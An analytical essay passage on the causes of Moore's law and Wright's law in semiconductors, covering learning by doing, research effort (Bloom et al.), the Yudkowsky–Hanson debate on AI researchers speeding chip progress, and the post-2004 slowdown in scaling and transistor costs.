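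If little learning carries over between generations, cumulative output can explain why a 64K chip gets cheaper but not why a 256K chip follows it. The steps between generations are large enough to account for the long-run trend alone. DRAM capacity quadrupled six times between the 4K and 16M chips, whose shipments began about 17 years apart in the data. Capacity per chip therefore grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.49 a year, slightly faster than the 0.446 a year at which DRAM costs fell over their longer record. So if a mature chip of each generation cost about as much to make as a mature chip of the last, learning within generations would have added nothing to the lasting decline and would only have determined how quickly each new chip became worth buying.

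The carry-over test relies on the shape of the cost curve, so it can detect only some kinds of carry-over. If old chips counted as experience, a firm would begin a new generation with a large stock of it, the first new chips would add little, and costs would fall slowly at first. Steep early declines therefore suggest little carry-over. But past production could also have led to better machines or cleaner factories that lowered the starting cost of the next chip. The test would miss this kind of progress because the equation gives every firm its own starting cost in each generation and takes that cost as given. Other economists have found carry-over between chip generations to be common, and Lafond and colleagues cite evidence of it between two generations of Lockheed airliners.

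### Do sales pay for the next generation?

Wright's law could still hold across generations if firms use the income from one chip to pay for the equipment and research behind the next. Past output would then cause progress even if nothing firms learned about yield carried over to the new chip. Irwin and Klenow's test can't rule this out, because that spending would lower the next chip's starting cost. They also had no data on what firms spent on research once production had begun.

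This is plausible, but it makes revenue the cause, and in the transistor record the industry's revenue grew by only about 0.13 a year while cumulative output grew by 0.58. If revenue stayed level for a decade, firms could spend as much on research each year as before, and whether progress slowed would depend on whether research was getting harder. If instead the number of transistors sold each year stayed level while prices kept falling, revenue would fall and research might shrink with it. Wright's law covers neither case because it is based only on the number of units produced.

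We can't choose between revenue and output from the historical fit. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) tried both revenue and production for integrated circuits. Sahal's identity held for both, as it does for any total that grows exponentially.

The money also doesn't have to come from earlier sales of the same product. Firms that entered with the 64K chip had no income from earlier DRAM. Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, then owned by the government, provided some Japanese firms with designs and production technology for 64K and 256K chips at little cost. A parent company or a lender will pay for a new plant if it expects the chips to sell, even if the firm hasn't sold any yet.

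Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, also attribute learning curves to expected sales. They studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company, using detailed records of costs and research and help from the company's staff. Costs followed cumulative output most closely for products that had received specific attention, particularly research into the production process. Experience on the factory floor had generally neither prompted nor guided that research.

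Cumulative output still predicted cost, because products that had sold well were expected to keep selling well. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and would save $1 on every unit. Ignoring interest, it is worth funding only if the company expects to make more than a million further units. Managers will therefore approve such projects only for their big sellers. Costs will then fall fastest for the products with the highest past output, even if nobody has learned anything from making them.

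This account makes different predictions from Wright's law. A huge order known to be a one-off should lower costs under Wright's law, but it would give a firm little reason to start research that pays off after the order is filled. A credible promise of large orders in five years could lower costs before the factory has made anything. The argument seems at least as strong for chips as for chemicals, because much of the cost of a new chip generation comes before the first sale. However, the evidence comes from one company and concerns better ways of making existing products, whereas a chipmaker's research must also produce the new design.

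### Progress before the first sale

In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies that improved significantly in cost and performance without commercial production. They attribute the gains to deliberate research that created new materials, changed processes or made features smaller. Smaller features are also the main source of progress in transistors, so at least one major part of the progress behind Moore's law can happen in a laboratory without a market.

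These cases show that progress doesn't require production. They are weaker evidence about how much production adds once sales begin, because making a laboratory device doesn't involve the yield problems of making millions in a factory. They also don't count against Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen. Firms often pay for research on unsold technologies because they expect to sell them eventually, so expected output could also explain some of these improvements.

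### Patents and new designs

In a 2014 working paper, Magee and colleagues looked for cases where research output didn't track calendar time. They collected performance data and patent counts for 28 kinds of technology that improved by 3% to 65% a year. An exponential trend in time fitted all 28 well, explaining more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. A power law in patents fitted much worse, explaining less than half of that variation in nine of the technologies. They found that performance followed an exponential trend even where the number of patents didn't grow exponentially.

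This appears to favour the calendar-time model over a research-effort model. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, take it to suggest that Moore's law is independent of measures of effort such as the total number of patents. They say an exponential trend in time can capture things such as science, ideas from other technologies and larger-scale production, and they don't claim that time itself causes progress.

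A patent count is a rough measure of research. It tends to rise with research spending, but a firm can also patent more because its lawyers advise it to, and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. The quality of patents seems to matter more than their number. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.76, across the same 28 technologies, between the rate of improvement and the average number of citations a patent receives in its first three years. Technologies with more influential patents tended to improve faster, as one would expect if research drives progress and simple counts measure research badly.

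*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* describes Wright's law in its highlights as "a shadow of Moore's Law" when designs change. The paper suggests that experience curves may suit a single design made in a single factory, and that a trend over time better describes a series of new designs. This distinction fits DRAM and the contrast between Wright's aircraft and Moore's chips. But the conclusion goes further than the data, because integrated circuits were the only technology for which Magee and colleagues also analysed production. Chip output had grown exponentially, so the two laws were bound to agree. The nine poor fits are evidence against patents as a predictor of progress, but provide little evidence about production.

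Basnet and Magee offer a reason why progress might be exponential in time without any reference to output. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas in pairs, and each attempt produces a new idea with probability P. The number of attempts in each step is half the number of ideas, so the stock of ideas grows by a factor of 1 + P/2. With P at 0.25 that is 12.5% a step, or a logarithmic rate K of 0.118. The rate at which a technology improves is then

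K × A/d,

where A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design and d is the number of other components that a change to one component typically disturbs. Transistor density has a high A, because halving every length fits four times as many transistors into the same area. The model can thus explain why chips improve faster than, say, electric motors while both follow exponential trends.

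However, the steady exponential depends on the assumption that effort grows too. The number of attempts rises with the stock of ideas, by 12.5% a step, and the model doesn't specify who makes them. Starting from 10 ideas, it reaches about 3,600 after 50 steps. If inventors could make only the original five attempts in every step, it would reach about 73 ideas.

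## Research effort as the cause: the 2008 Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange and the count of chip researchers

If progress depends on how much work inventors do, then inventors who worked faster should speed it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, put this argument to the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts and comments in December 2008, when they were debating how fast progress would go once machines could do the research themselves. Moore's law was the obvious test case, because nobody could say how it would change with a different kind of researcher. Economists later counted the research effort behind Moore's law, so the argument can now be quantified.

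### Three readings of one curve

Yudkowsky complained that people pick an explanation that fits the past and then treat the fit as proof. He gave three explanations that fit Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip might depend on calendar time. It might depend on investment in research and factories, with diminishing returns if investment had grown even faster than computing power. Or it might depend on the work of human researchers who think at a certain speed. The last two are research-effort models, with effort measured in money or in thinking.

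The investment version turned out to need a correction. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reports that Intel's research and factory spending did grow exponentially, but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. So each dollar of investment bought more computing than before, though fewer doublings. Whether returns diminish depends on which of these one counts, and the same ambiguity returns in the economists' work. (Some AI forecasters have since plotted progress against investment too.)

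Thinking speed is the hardest of the three to test because it has never changed. Researchers in 2008 had the same kind of brain as researchers in 1965, so each calendar year always contained one year of thinking per person. Yudkowsky therefore used a thought experiment, asking whether transistor counts would still have doubled on the same dates if the researchers of the previous fifty years had been programs running on the latest generation of chips.

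Yudkowsky thought the idea absurd, and in 2013 he gave a more extreme version. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Taken literally, the calendar-time model implies that they would still need 18 months for the next doubling.

This is a good argument against time as a cause, but it weakens forecasts based on the date only when they extend the trend past the point where the researchers themselves change. Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart continued Moore's law at its old pace into an era of computers a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil's off-the-cuff answer was that machine superintelligence would provide what was needed to keep the trend going. His answer assumes that the trend is fixed and that the researchers adjust to it.

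### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, turned the thought experiment into an equation. Let y be subjective time, the amount of time researchers have experienced while working, and let s be the speed of computers. Suppose speed is exponential in subjective time:

s = e^y.

One unit of time here is the period in which speed grows by a factor of e, which is about 26 months if speed doubles every 18 months. For human researchers, subjective time equals calendar time t, so s = e^t, which is the ordinary Moore's law.

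Now let the researchers run on the chips they design. When computers are s times faster, each calendar month contains s months of subjective time:

dy/dt = s = e^y.

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where the constant C depends on the starting point. Therefore

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t).

Speed goes to infinity at t = C. Researchers who start at human speed reach that point after one unit of time, or 26 months.

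Yudkowsky also gives a version in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. Researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, for a total of 36 months. This is longer than the 26 months in the continuous version because the researchers don't speed up until a doubling is complete. In the continuous version, the first doubling takes 13 months and the second 6.5.

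Yudkowsky did not present this as a forecast. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and pointed out that nothing can do infinite computation in finite time. It deals only with faster minds, though he thought smarter ones mattered far more. It also depends on assuming that robot hands and sensors speed up along with the chips, that there are no physical limits, and that the customers and investors run on the chips too.

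The equation also doesn't require progress to be exponential forever. If chips would have stagnated for ten years in a human world, they stagnate for ten subjective years in this one. With computers 64 times faster, ten subjective years take less than two calendar months.

The assumption about customers and investors matters to the larger dispute because if the whole economy runs s times faster, factories also turn out chips s times faster. Cumulative output then grows at r·s per calendar year, and under Wright's law cost falls at b·r·s, which is m·s by Sahal's identity. Yudkowsky derived the same acceleration from research. So the thought experiment counts against calendar time but doesn't distinguish between research and production. Distinguishing them would require speeding up the researchers but not the factories.

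### Hanson's replies

Hanson objected mainly to the method. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories, and Hanson wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He gave more weight to economists' growth models than to newly invented theories, because economists had spent decades checking those models against data and against each other. He did not deny that the growth models could produce very fast growth.

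Hanson proposed treating labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He also proposed using learning by doing, which he described as the simplest standard model of growth from within an economy. In that model productivity rises with practice, much as in Wright's law. He called Yudkowsky's equation "extremely stark" because it left out items that even the simplest growth models include.

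Hanson had tried this approach himself in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he called an early and crude attempt. Yudkowsky replied that the paper assumed a path for falling computer prices that didn't depend on who was doing the research. The abstract does describe an "exogenous" growth model, meaning one in which growth comes from a source outside the model, although Hanson called it endogenous in the exchange. If Yudkowsky read the paper correctly, it can show how Moore's law would affect an economy of machine workers, but not how research by those workers would change the pace of Moore's law.

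Hanson's general rule seems right, but it helps little here. Learning by doing has been through far more tests than Yudkowsky's equation, including the wartime ones. But the evidence on transistors is so weak that the rough 95% range for the learning exponent runs from 0.1 to 1.3.

Yudkowsky defended looking for causes by citing the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the US central bank was holding inflation down, economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and vice versa. When, to reduce unemployment, the bank stopped holding inflation down, employers and workers changed their expectations and the old relationship shifted. Moore's law may likewise hold only while the people behind it behave as before. The critique is a reason to expect a break, but it gives no estimate of its size.

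### More researchers or faster ones

Hanson treats labour as a single quantity, so having a hundred times as many researchers counts the same as having the original researchers think a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky thought speed was worth more, because much research has to happen in sequence. Nobody can build on a discovery until someone has made it. Anyone with computers a hundred times faster could run a hundred times as many researchers or run the same ones a hundred times as fast, and would pick whichever worked better.

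His evidence from the chip industry was that Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to bring out new generations twice as fast. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling that would have been hard but possible. This suggests that extra researchers bring less than proportional gains, but the reason is less clear. A firm may also hold back because it expects to use discoveries made elsewhere, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out to Yudkowsky, or because customers wouldn't pay enough for the faster schedule.

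Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ below one. With λ at 3/4, a hundred times as many researchers do only about 32 times as much useful work. Researchers who think a hundred times faster would do a hundred times as much, if everything they depend on speeds up too. Hanson accepted in the exchange that a model could reasonably let research labour respond to workers' speed in its own way.

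That proviso is the weak point in Yudkowsky's case. Chip researchers have to make test wafers and wait for the results. If nine of the 18 months in a generation are spent thinking and nine on fabrication that can't be sped up, researchers who think 64 times faster would still need 9 months and 4 days. Making them a million times faster would save only those four days. Progress would be about twice as fast as before, but it would stay exponential and never reach infinite speed.

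In 2013 Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that equipment can limit research. Particle physics and astronomy depend on accelerators and telescopes, he wrote, so physicists who worked faster would mostly be more frustrated. He also noted that most laboratories close overnight, and took this as a sign that they are limited more by researchers' thinking than by equipment. By that test, a chip plant that runs its expensive tools day and night would be limited more by equipment. Yudkowsky argued that investment would go to whatever was slowing progress, so slow tools would get faster, but he conceded that better tools take a long time to build.

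### What better office computers do

One commenter had argued that Moore's law was self-reinforcing because chip engineers already use computers, but Yudkowsky doubted it. He guessed that Intel's engineers might take 19 months per doubling instead of 18 if they had to use computers from 1998, and 17 months if they received sealed computers from 2018. In the scenario his equation describes, by contrast, giving the researchers chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster.

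A commenter called Jed disagreed. He said he had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, and that more computing power brought faster progress there, probably in close to direct proportion. Engineers had to simulate the physics of a chip to find the paths that limited its speed, and the quality of the simulation depended on the computers available. Intel couldn't easily substitute many slow processors for a fast one, because few people could write the software. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how much the work relied on simulating physics.

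Jed's later, more careful estimate is more useful. He thought that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could go through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation. He conservatively assumed that better computers would have no effect on that experimentation.

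If so, Jed and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different quantities. Better computers could greatly improve what designers do with a given number of transistors, and so raise computing per dollar, while the number of transistors per chip stayed close to its old schedule. Likewise, AI that designs circuits can shorten the design stage to almost nothing, but it affects density only to the extent that it also reduces the number of experiments needed to develop a new process.

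This is one person's recollection under a first name, and it doesn't settle the size of the effect. Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so designers had mostly used faster computers to keep up with the harder work. This helps to explain why the feedback is hard to see.

### Counting the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

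In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of chip researchers from spending rather than a headcount. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world, then divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. If firms spend $100 million in a year when such a person earns $50,000, they count as employing 2,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money went on equipment. A less talented researcher who earns half as much counts as half a researcher.

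Bloom and colleagues measured results by the number of transistors on a processor chip, which they assumed grew at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 (a doubling every two years). They defined research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. Since they held the growth rate constant, productivity had to fall by the same factor as the number of effective researchers rose, which was 18, or 6.8% a year.

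That result rules out the model in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, which many theories of economic growth assume. Under that model, an 18-fold increase in research effort should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks.

### Why steady progress needs growing effort

Bloom and colleagues suggest a model that fits better. Let N be the number of transistors on a chip and S the research effort. Then

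growth rate of N = a·S / N^β,

where a is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as chips improve. If β is zero, this is the model they rejected. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year.

For the growth rate to stay constant, S must keep pace with N^β. Effort then has to grow β times as fast as the number of transistors:

growth of S = β × growth of N.

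Effort grew by 6.8% a year and transistors by 35%, so β is 0.068/0.35, or about 0.2. At that value, every 32-fold increase in transistors doubles the effort needed to maintain the same growth rate, since 32^0.2 = 2.

The same equation shows what happens if effort stops growing. Writing it as N^(β−1) · dN/dt = a·S and integrating, N^β rises in proportion to the total research done. With S frozen that total grows along a straight line, so after T years

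N(T)/N(0) = (1 + β·g·T)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 0.35 and β at 0.2, ten years of frozen effort multiply the number of transistors by 1.7^5, or about 14. The calendar-time model gives 33. By the end of the decade a doubling takes 3.4 years instead of two. If the growth of research effort doubles to 14% a year instead, the equation gives about a 100-fold increase.

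Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which research to count. The last two columns below follow from their growth rates.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | Transistor gain over ten years of frozen effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 17-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 16-fold |
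| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 14-fold |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 14-fold |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 9-fold |

Intel's 347-fold rise is a poor guide to the industry because it mostly reflects the company's own growth. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the research spending in the sample. Across the other rows, the frozen-effort forecast changes surprisingly little depending on which research is counted.

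### Is β a cause or a ratio?

Once the early years no longer matter, N in the integrated equation is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. This is Wright's law with research in place of output, and each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the number of transistors by about 32.

Bloom and colleagues calculate β as the ratio of two growth rates, like the learning exponent in Sahal's identity, so it has the same weakness. They would have found the same 0.2 even if research had done nothing for transistors and firms had raised their budgets only because the industry was prospering.

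Causation may also run in the other direction, from the expected trend to research effort. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling of density as a target. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected, spending more when the next step was hard and less when it was easy. A smooth trend can then hide large variations in difficulty. Progress would appear to depend on calendar time because managers set spending to keep to the schedule, and it would leave the trend once they could no longer afford the research needed.

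Such a target also makes a regression of progress on effort misleading. When research was hardest, firms would spend the most and still only hit the target, so the extra effort would seem to achieve nothing. Measuring the effect of research would take a natural experiment in research budgets, like the wartime experiment in output.

### Objections to the count

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the choice of steady exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling has to add another 32 million times the original density. It would be odd if that took no more people than the first doubling did. (The item gives the rise in researchers as 25-fold, where the paper has 18.)

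This is a fair point about the title. Over the 43 years studied, doubling every two years multiplies the transistor count about three million times. Since the number of effective researchers grew 18-fold, each one in 2014 was adding some 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. Ideas have become harder to find only if an idea means a fixed percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. But forecasting Moore's law depends on percentage growth, so the objection doesn't change β.

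The blog Nintil went through the list of firms, which includes companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices that probably did little to raise transistor counts. In recent years, Intel's spending far exceeds everyone else's, and Intel may have become worse at research. Its rival AMD raised research spending only 2.4-fold from 1996 to 2015, compared with 6.7-fold at Intel, and later improved its processors much faster.

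Nintil then recounted using only the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment makers, leaving out firms that mainly design chips. After adjusting for wages, their research effort rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015, and Nintil concluded that the result stands. Nintil compares this with the paper's lowest estimate, which is also an 8-fold rise, but over 43 years rather than 20. The recount implies that effort grew about 10% a year and that β is 0.3, so progress was getting harder faster than in the baseline. Some of the growth in effort must reflect TSMC's own expansion, because the count starts in the first year of TSMC's figures, much as the Intel-only row starts when Intel was small.

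Other errors could bias the estimate in either direction. If the data miss more research in the 1970s than later, the measured rise in effort is too large. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this by including firms that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild. Ideas borrowed from other fields would make chip research look more productive than it was. Some of the spending went on lower power consumption or other features that a transistor count doesn't measure, so effort aimed at density alone may have grown more slowly.

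They also repeated the calculation with λ set to 3/4 to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. Research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. An error large enough to make the decline disappear seems very unlikely.

### The thought experiment with diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's equation left out the possibility that each doubling takes more work than the last, and the estimate of β makes it possible to add this. Keep the number of researchers fixed and let their speed rise in proportion to N. Effort is then proportional to N, and the growth rate becomes

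g · N^(1−β),

with N measured relative to its starting value. The growth rate still rises as chips improve, provided β is below one, and N still becomes infinite at a finite date, 1/((1−β)·g). With an 18-month doubling time and a β of 0.2, this is about 32 months instead of 26.

Diminishing returns would prevent the runaway only if β were at least one. But then research effort growing at 6.8% a year could have raised the number of transistors by at most 6.8% a year, a doubling every ten years. Within this model, Yudkowsky was right in his general argument that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to stop the explosion would also have made human engineers' progress much slower than it was.

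The model ignores manufacturing time, however. If each generation took nine months to fabricate, progress could be at most twice as fast as before, whatever the value of β. Yudkowsky came to give such delays a good deal of weight, and by 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an AI's self-improvement, because better algorithms and more of the existing hardware would help sooner than a new generation of chip plants.

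## The slowdown in transistor scaling since the mid-2000s

The slowdown in chip progress since the mid-2000s tests the three models. Clock speeds stalled around 2004. Around 2012, chip designers began to complain that new processes no longer made transistors cheaper, and after 2014 Intel fell behind its two-year schedule. Transistor density kept rising throughout. The output model predicts that growth in output slowed before progress did, while the time model predicts no slowdown.

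### Why clock speeds stalled

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Suppose engineers multiply every length, and also the operating voltage, by 0.7. The transistor's area halves. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls to 0.7 of its old value, and it switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 40% faster. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changes by a factor of

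0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49.

Dennard scaling made every new generation of chips faster as well as denser. Each transistor used half the power and half the area of one in the previous generation, so heat per square millimetre stayed the same.

Engineers eventually had to stop lowering transistor voltages because transistors leak current when they are supposed to be off, and the leakage gets worse as the voltage falls. At a fixed voltage, each generation multiplies a transistor's power use (capacitance × voltage² × frequency) by 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003–04, when removing the heat would have required expensive cooling. Intel's fastest chips stayed at about 4 GHz for more than a decade.

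Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This speeds up a program only if its work can be divided among the cores. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, four cores make it about three times as fast, sixteen make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Flamm finds that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on a standard set of integer programs rose by 58% a year in 1995–2000, 33% in 2000–2004 and 17% in 2005–2016.

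Heat also limited the use of extra cores. Even at a constant clock speed and voltage, each generation cuts power per transistor only to 0.7 of its previous value while doubling density, so heat per unit area rises by 40%. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 chips might have to keep as many as half their cores switched off.

### Density and the names of generations

Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a node and used to name it after the smallest feature they could print. Each new node shrank that length by 30%, which doubled transistor density. The numbers in the names kept falling by about 30% per node after the features stopped shrinking by that much.

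The website Live in the Future has compiled the transistor densities that manufacturers and outside analysts publish for each process generation at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, along with estimates of TSMC's wafer prices.

| TSMC generation | Production began | Million transistors per mm² | Estimated wafer price | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2.5 | $2,000 | $11.30 |
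| 65 nm | 2006 | 4.2 | $2,300 | $7.74 |
| 40 nm | 2009 | 8.5 | $2,600 | $4.32 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 15.3 | $3,000 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 28.9 | $4,600 | $2.25 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 48.2 | $6,000 | $1.76 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 91.2 | $10,000 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 171.3 | $16,000 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 291.8 | $20,000 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 358.5 | $30,000 | $1.18 |

If process names were lengths, going from 90 to 2 nanometres would have raised transistor density about 2,000-fold, but the published figures rise 143-fold. At the 2-nanometre density, each transistor has, on average, a square about 53 nanometres across. The names are also hard to compare between firms. Flamm reports a common view in the industry that TSMC's 10-nanometre process was only about half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre one.

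Published densities are higher than those of real chips. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* defines effective density as the average for a real product, which depends on the design as well as the process. Intel's newer measure is a weighted average of two small standard circuits, and Flamm notes that it omits the extra space that wiring takes up. In Intel's own figures for 2002 to 2012, the area per transistor shrank by 38% a generation instead of 50%. At that rate, density doubles every 2.9 years even if a new generation arrives every two.

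Intel introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014, on schedule. In 2015 it expected the next, at 10 nanometres, in about three years, but the first 10-nanometre processors shipped in 2019. TSMC had no such gap, and its published density doubled every 2.7 years from 2004 to 2011 and every 2.6 years from 2011 to 2022. The step to 2 nanometres, TSMC's latest process, took three years and raised density by only 23%, which may be the start of a slowdown or just one weak generation. According to Evertiq, TSMC plans two further generations, A14 and A10, for 2027 to 2030.

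Other measures slowed at other times. IC Insights' *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020) puts growth in transistors per DRAM chip at about 45% a year through the early 2000s and about 20% after that. Makers of flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, began to stack cells vertically because shrinking them further was no longer worthwhile. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows that the number of transistors per processor still doubled about every two years up to 2021. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* argues that the law can't end because it only changes form. That may be true of the name, but a forecaster has to use the same quantity throughout.

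### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* traces this claim to a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a chip-technology company. Milind Shah of Google later presented similar figures, in which 100 million logic gates cost at least as much in every later process as they did at 28 nanometres. *Cost of transistors* reaches the same result with figures from the chip designer Marvell.

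The estimates for TSMC are more favourable. They show the cost per transistor falling by about 18% a year from 2004 to 2011 and by 9% a year from 2011 to 2022, then rising by 22% in total at 2 nanometres. Density grew about as fast in the second period as in the first, but the annual cost decline halved because wafer price growth increased from 6% to 19% a year.

Manufacturers had also stopped moving to larger wafers, which used to offset higher processing costs. The last move, to 300 millimetres, came around 2002. Intel had expected to use 450-millimetre wafers for its 22-nanometre generation, but the industry never adopted them.

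None of these estimates is a measured production cost, and they disagree partly because they count different things. The TSMC figures assume that a customer fills the whole wafer at the published density and that every chip works. Shah's and Marvell's figures are for logic gates, so they depend on how many gates designers can actually fit and use.

The cost per transistor also depends on how many chips a customer orders. Flamm quotes $10 million to $18 million for a set of 14-nanometre photomasks and calculates a processing cost of roughly $6,000 to $10,000 per wafer. Spread over 100,000 wafers, the masks add less than $200 to each. Over 500 wafers, they add at least $20,000 to each, more than the cost of processing it. Transistors could therefore get cheaper for Intel and more expensive for a small firm, and the two could honestly report opposite trends. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre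 generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years.

Intel has given conflicting figures for how fast its cost per transistor fell. In 2012 it told investors that the cost had fallen by around 30% a year in the early 2000s and by about 18% a year more recently. In 2015 it put the decline at 12–18% a year for most of the same period and said the decline was speeding up. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from basing its figures on the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical area per transistor. Intel also projected a 21% yearly fall for its 10-nanometre process. That process took more than five years to arrive, and the same saving spread over that time comes to under 10% a year.

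PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* objects that if transistors had stopped getting cheaper, a high-end desktop processor would now cost several thousand dollars. This is a reasonable check because a processor contains little besides the chip. But its price also covers design costs and profit, which can shrink when manufacturing gets more expensive.

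### What the price indexes measure

Economists disagree about how fast the price of processors of a given quality has fallen. In official US figures, processor prices fell by nearly 50% a year around 2000 and by 3% a year in 2011–2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that most of this slowdown comes from the method used to measure prices.

The official index appears to be a matched-model index, which follows the price of each chip for as long as it stays on sale. Suppose a maker sells a chip for $300, then releases one that is twice as fast at the same price. Performance now costs half as much, but the index shows this only if the maker cuts the old chip to $150. Intel used to make such cuts but later mostly stopped. Within a year of launch, it had cut the price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about a fifth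 of those introduced after 2009.

Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how price depends on quality. They measured quality by benchmark performance and used only prices from each chip's first year. Their index fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by 6% a year.

Flamm also built a hedonic index, but used a long list of technical features, such as clock speed, cores and cache memory, and prices from a chip's whole time on sale. This index fell 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2014. Flamm objects that a regression on performance alone leaves out part of the price, because features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. In support of this, Sawyer and So (2017) found that adding the features to an index like the one Byrne and colleagues had built made the decline much smaller. Byrne and colleagues object that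 clock speed stopped tracking what a chip could do after 2004, so an index based on technical features misses real gains.

A cruder calculation avoids both regressions. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no late slowdown, and that performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (0.89/1.29 = 0.69). With Flamm's lower figure of 17% for annual performance growth, the fall is 24%. Buyers of new chips therefore probably kept getting much more for their money, though that price may not have fallen by as much as 42% a year.

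List prices may also hide discounts. Flamm compared list prices with retail prices for 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006, but those data stop in 2010, before most of the disputed period. Byrne and colleagues also leave unexplained why computers didn't get cheaper too if processors did, a question they raise in Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*.

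These indexes measure computing performance per dollar, not the cost of a transistor. The price also includes Intel's profit margin, which Intel set out to raise from about 2010 as AMD weakened. Memory prices are better evidence of a real slowdown, since one gigabit is much like another. A Bank of Korea index for exported DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. But three firms made over 80% of the world's DRAM by 2011, so weaker competition could explain some of the change.

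### Output and investment before and after

SEMI, a trade association for the chip supply chain, publishes the area of silicon wafers shipped each year, a measure of output that doesn't rise just because transistors shrink. Annual shipments grew from 6.3 billion square inches in 2004 (Semiconductor Digest, *Silicon Wafer Shipments Continue Growth Trend in '05*, 2006) to 13.0 billion in 2025 (SEMI, 2026).

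| Period | Yearly growth in silicon area | Progress over the same years |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 11% | Clock speeds flat; Intel on a two-year cycle |
| 2007–2013 | 1% | Intel still on time; first complaints about transistor costs |
| 2013–2018 | 7% | Intel stuck at 14 nm; TSMC on schedule |
| 2018–2025 | 0.3% | TSMC's published density up almost fourfold |

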